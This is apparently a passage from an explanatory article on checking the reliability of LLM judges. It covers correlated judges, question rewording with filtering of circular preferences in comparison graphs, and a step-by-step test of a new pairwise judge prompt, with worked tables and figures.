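Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so the three provided as much independent evidence as an effective number of 1.4 judges. Their majority was still right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the ten open judges. A few accurate judges can be better than many independent but weak ones.

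### Rewording the questions and filtering the results

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) combines averaging with a filter for circular preferences. GPT-5.2 wrote four paraphrases of each of the 80 MT-Bench questions, and 20 models answered all five versions. A judge then compared all 190 pairs of models on each version. The results for one version form a comparison graph, with a point for each model and an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser.

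This gave 50 graphs for each of the eight question categories. The researchers counted the circles of three or four models in each graph, leaving out those made entirely of ties. They kept the 25 graphs with the fewest circles, repeatedly drew 20 of them and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. They measured how far the resulting ranking was from one based on human votes, on a scale from 0 (identical order) to 1 (reversed order).

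| Method | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus 14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions, filtered | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Reworded questions, unfiltered | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Original questions only | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Original questions, sampled repeatedly and filtered | 0.121 | 0.122 |

The filtered method had the best average for both judges, though it came first in only five of the eight categories for GPT-5 and four for M-Prometheus. The improvement is modest. For GPT-5, the rank correlation with the human ranking rises from about 0.85 with the original questions to 0.89 with the full method, and most of that gain comes from the filter. The researchers use the last row to argue that rewording does more than repeated sampling, but the comparison is hard to interpret because repeated sampling also did much worse than the original questions alone.

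The main experiment doesn't test averaging over judge prompts, because it reworded the questions that the models answered, which changed the answers too. Huang and colleagues ran a smaller test of that with M-Prometheus, keeping the answers fixed and rewording only the judge's instruction. Without the filter, averaging did no better than a single graph on coding (a distance of 0.066 against 0.060) and about the same on maths (0.043 against 0.044). With the filter, the distances fell to 0.057 on coding and 0.031 on maths.

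Huang and colleagues point out that filtering can't remove a consistent bias. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a circle, so the filter would keep all of its graphs. Fewer circles also don't always mean a better ranking. Rewording the questions usually increased the number of circles, even though the final rankings were better.

### Checking a new judge prompt

Suppose a team wants to add "ignore citations" to a pairwise judge prompt. A test set of 100 pairs could catch the main problems:

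| Type of pair | Pairs | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 10 | Tie |
| Same content, different presentation | 20 | Tie |
| One answer is wrong | 20 | The correct answer |
| One answer lacks a necessary step | 30 | The complete answer |
| Ordinary answers that people have compared | 20 | The human verdict |

Pairs with a known gap are easy to make. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes a good answer and damages it in a controlled way, so the original should win. A person should check that the damage makes the answer worse, since deleting a sentence can improve it. The better answer should have the citations in half of these pairs, because if the worse answer always has them, a judge that penalizes citations will pass.

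*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also mixes changes that should alter the verdict with changes that shouldn't, so a judge can't pass by always declaring a tie.

The check then has five steps.

1. **Write a second wording.** The paraphrase has to ask for the same thing, with the same standard and the same meaning for each verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) has a useful design in which every judge sees each pair in both orders with three rubrics. But one of those rubrics rejects an answer for any material error, so a different verdict may be correct.

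2. **Run everything twice.** With 100 pairs, two orders, two wordings and two runs, this takes 800 calls. Running the old prompt in both orders, twice, adds 400. As in the current benchmark by Bellibatlu, using both orders keeps a judge from scoring well by always answering "A".

3. **Subtract the repeat disagreement.** Suppose verdicts change on 5% of repeats with the new prompt and 7% with the paraphrase, or 6% on average. If they change on 10% of comparisons between the two wordings, the wording accounts for 4 points. If swapping the answers changes 14% with the new prompt, the order accounts for 14 − 5 = 9 points.

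4. **Set a margin in advance.** *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) calls an effect a bias only if it changes more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. In 88 tests of decision models, 81 effects were statistically significant but only 43 passed that margin. By this standard, the order effect of 9 points needs attention and the wording effect of 4 doesn't.

5. **Count right verdicts separately for each type of pair.** One run in both orders might give these results:

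| Type of pair | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Same content, different presentation | 18 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| One answer is wrong | 39 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| One answer lacks a necessary step | 57 of 60 | 45 of 60 |

With the new prompt, the judge almost stops preferring citations, but it also misses 12 more of the real differences. If those 12 come from six pairs, each lost in both orders, and no pair improved, a result this one-sided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The team should try a milder warning and run the check again, preferably with some new pairs to avoid fitting the prompt to the test.

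More detailed prompts can also change the direction of a judge's errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check answers to hard exam questions against the correct ones. More detailed prompts rarely changed accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but they lowered the share of errors that were too lenient by 28.9 percentage points. That shift amounts to only about 6 verdicts in 600, but it could matter in a safety evaluation, where wrongly passing a response is usually worse than wrongly failing one.

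A set this small will reveal only large problems, since a judge that makes no mistakes on 20 pairs could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%.
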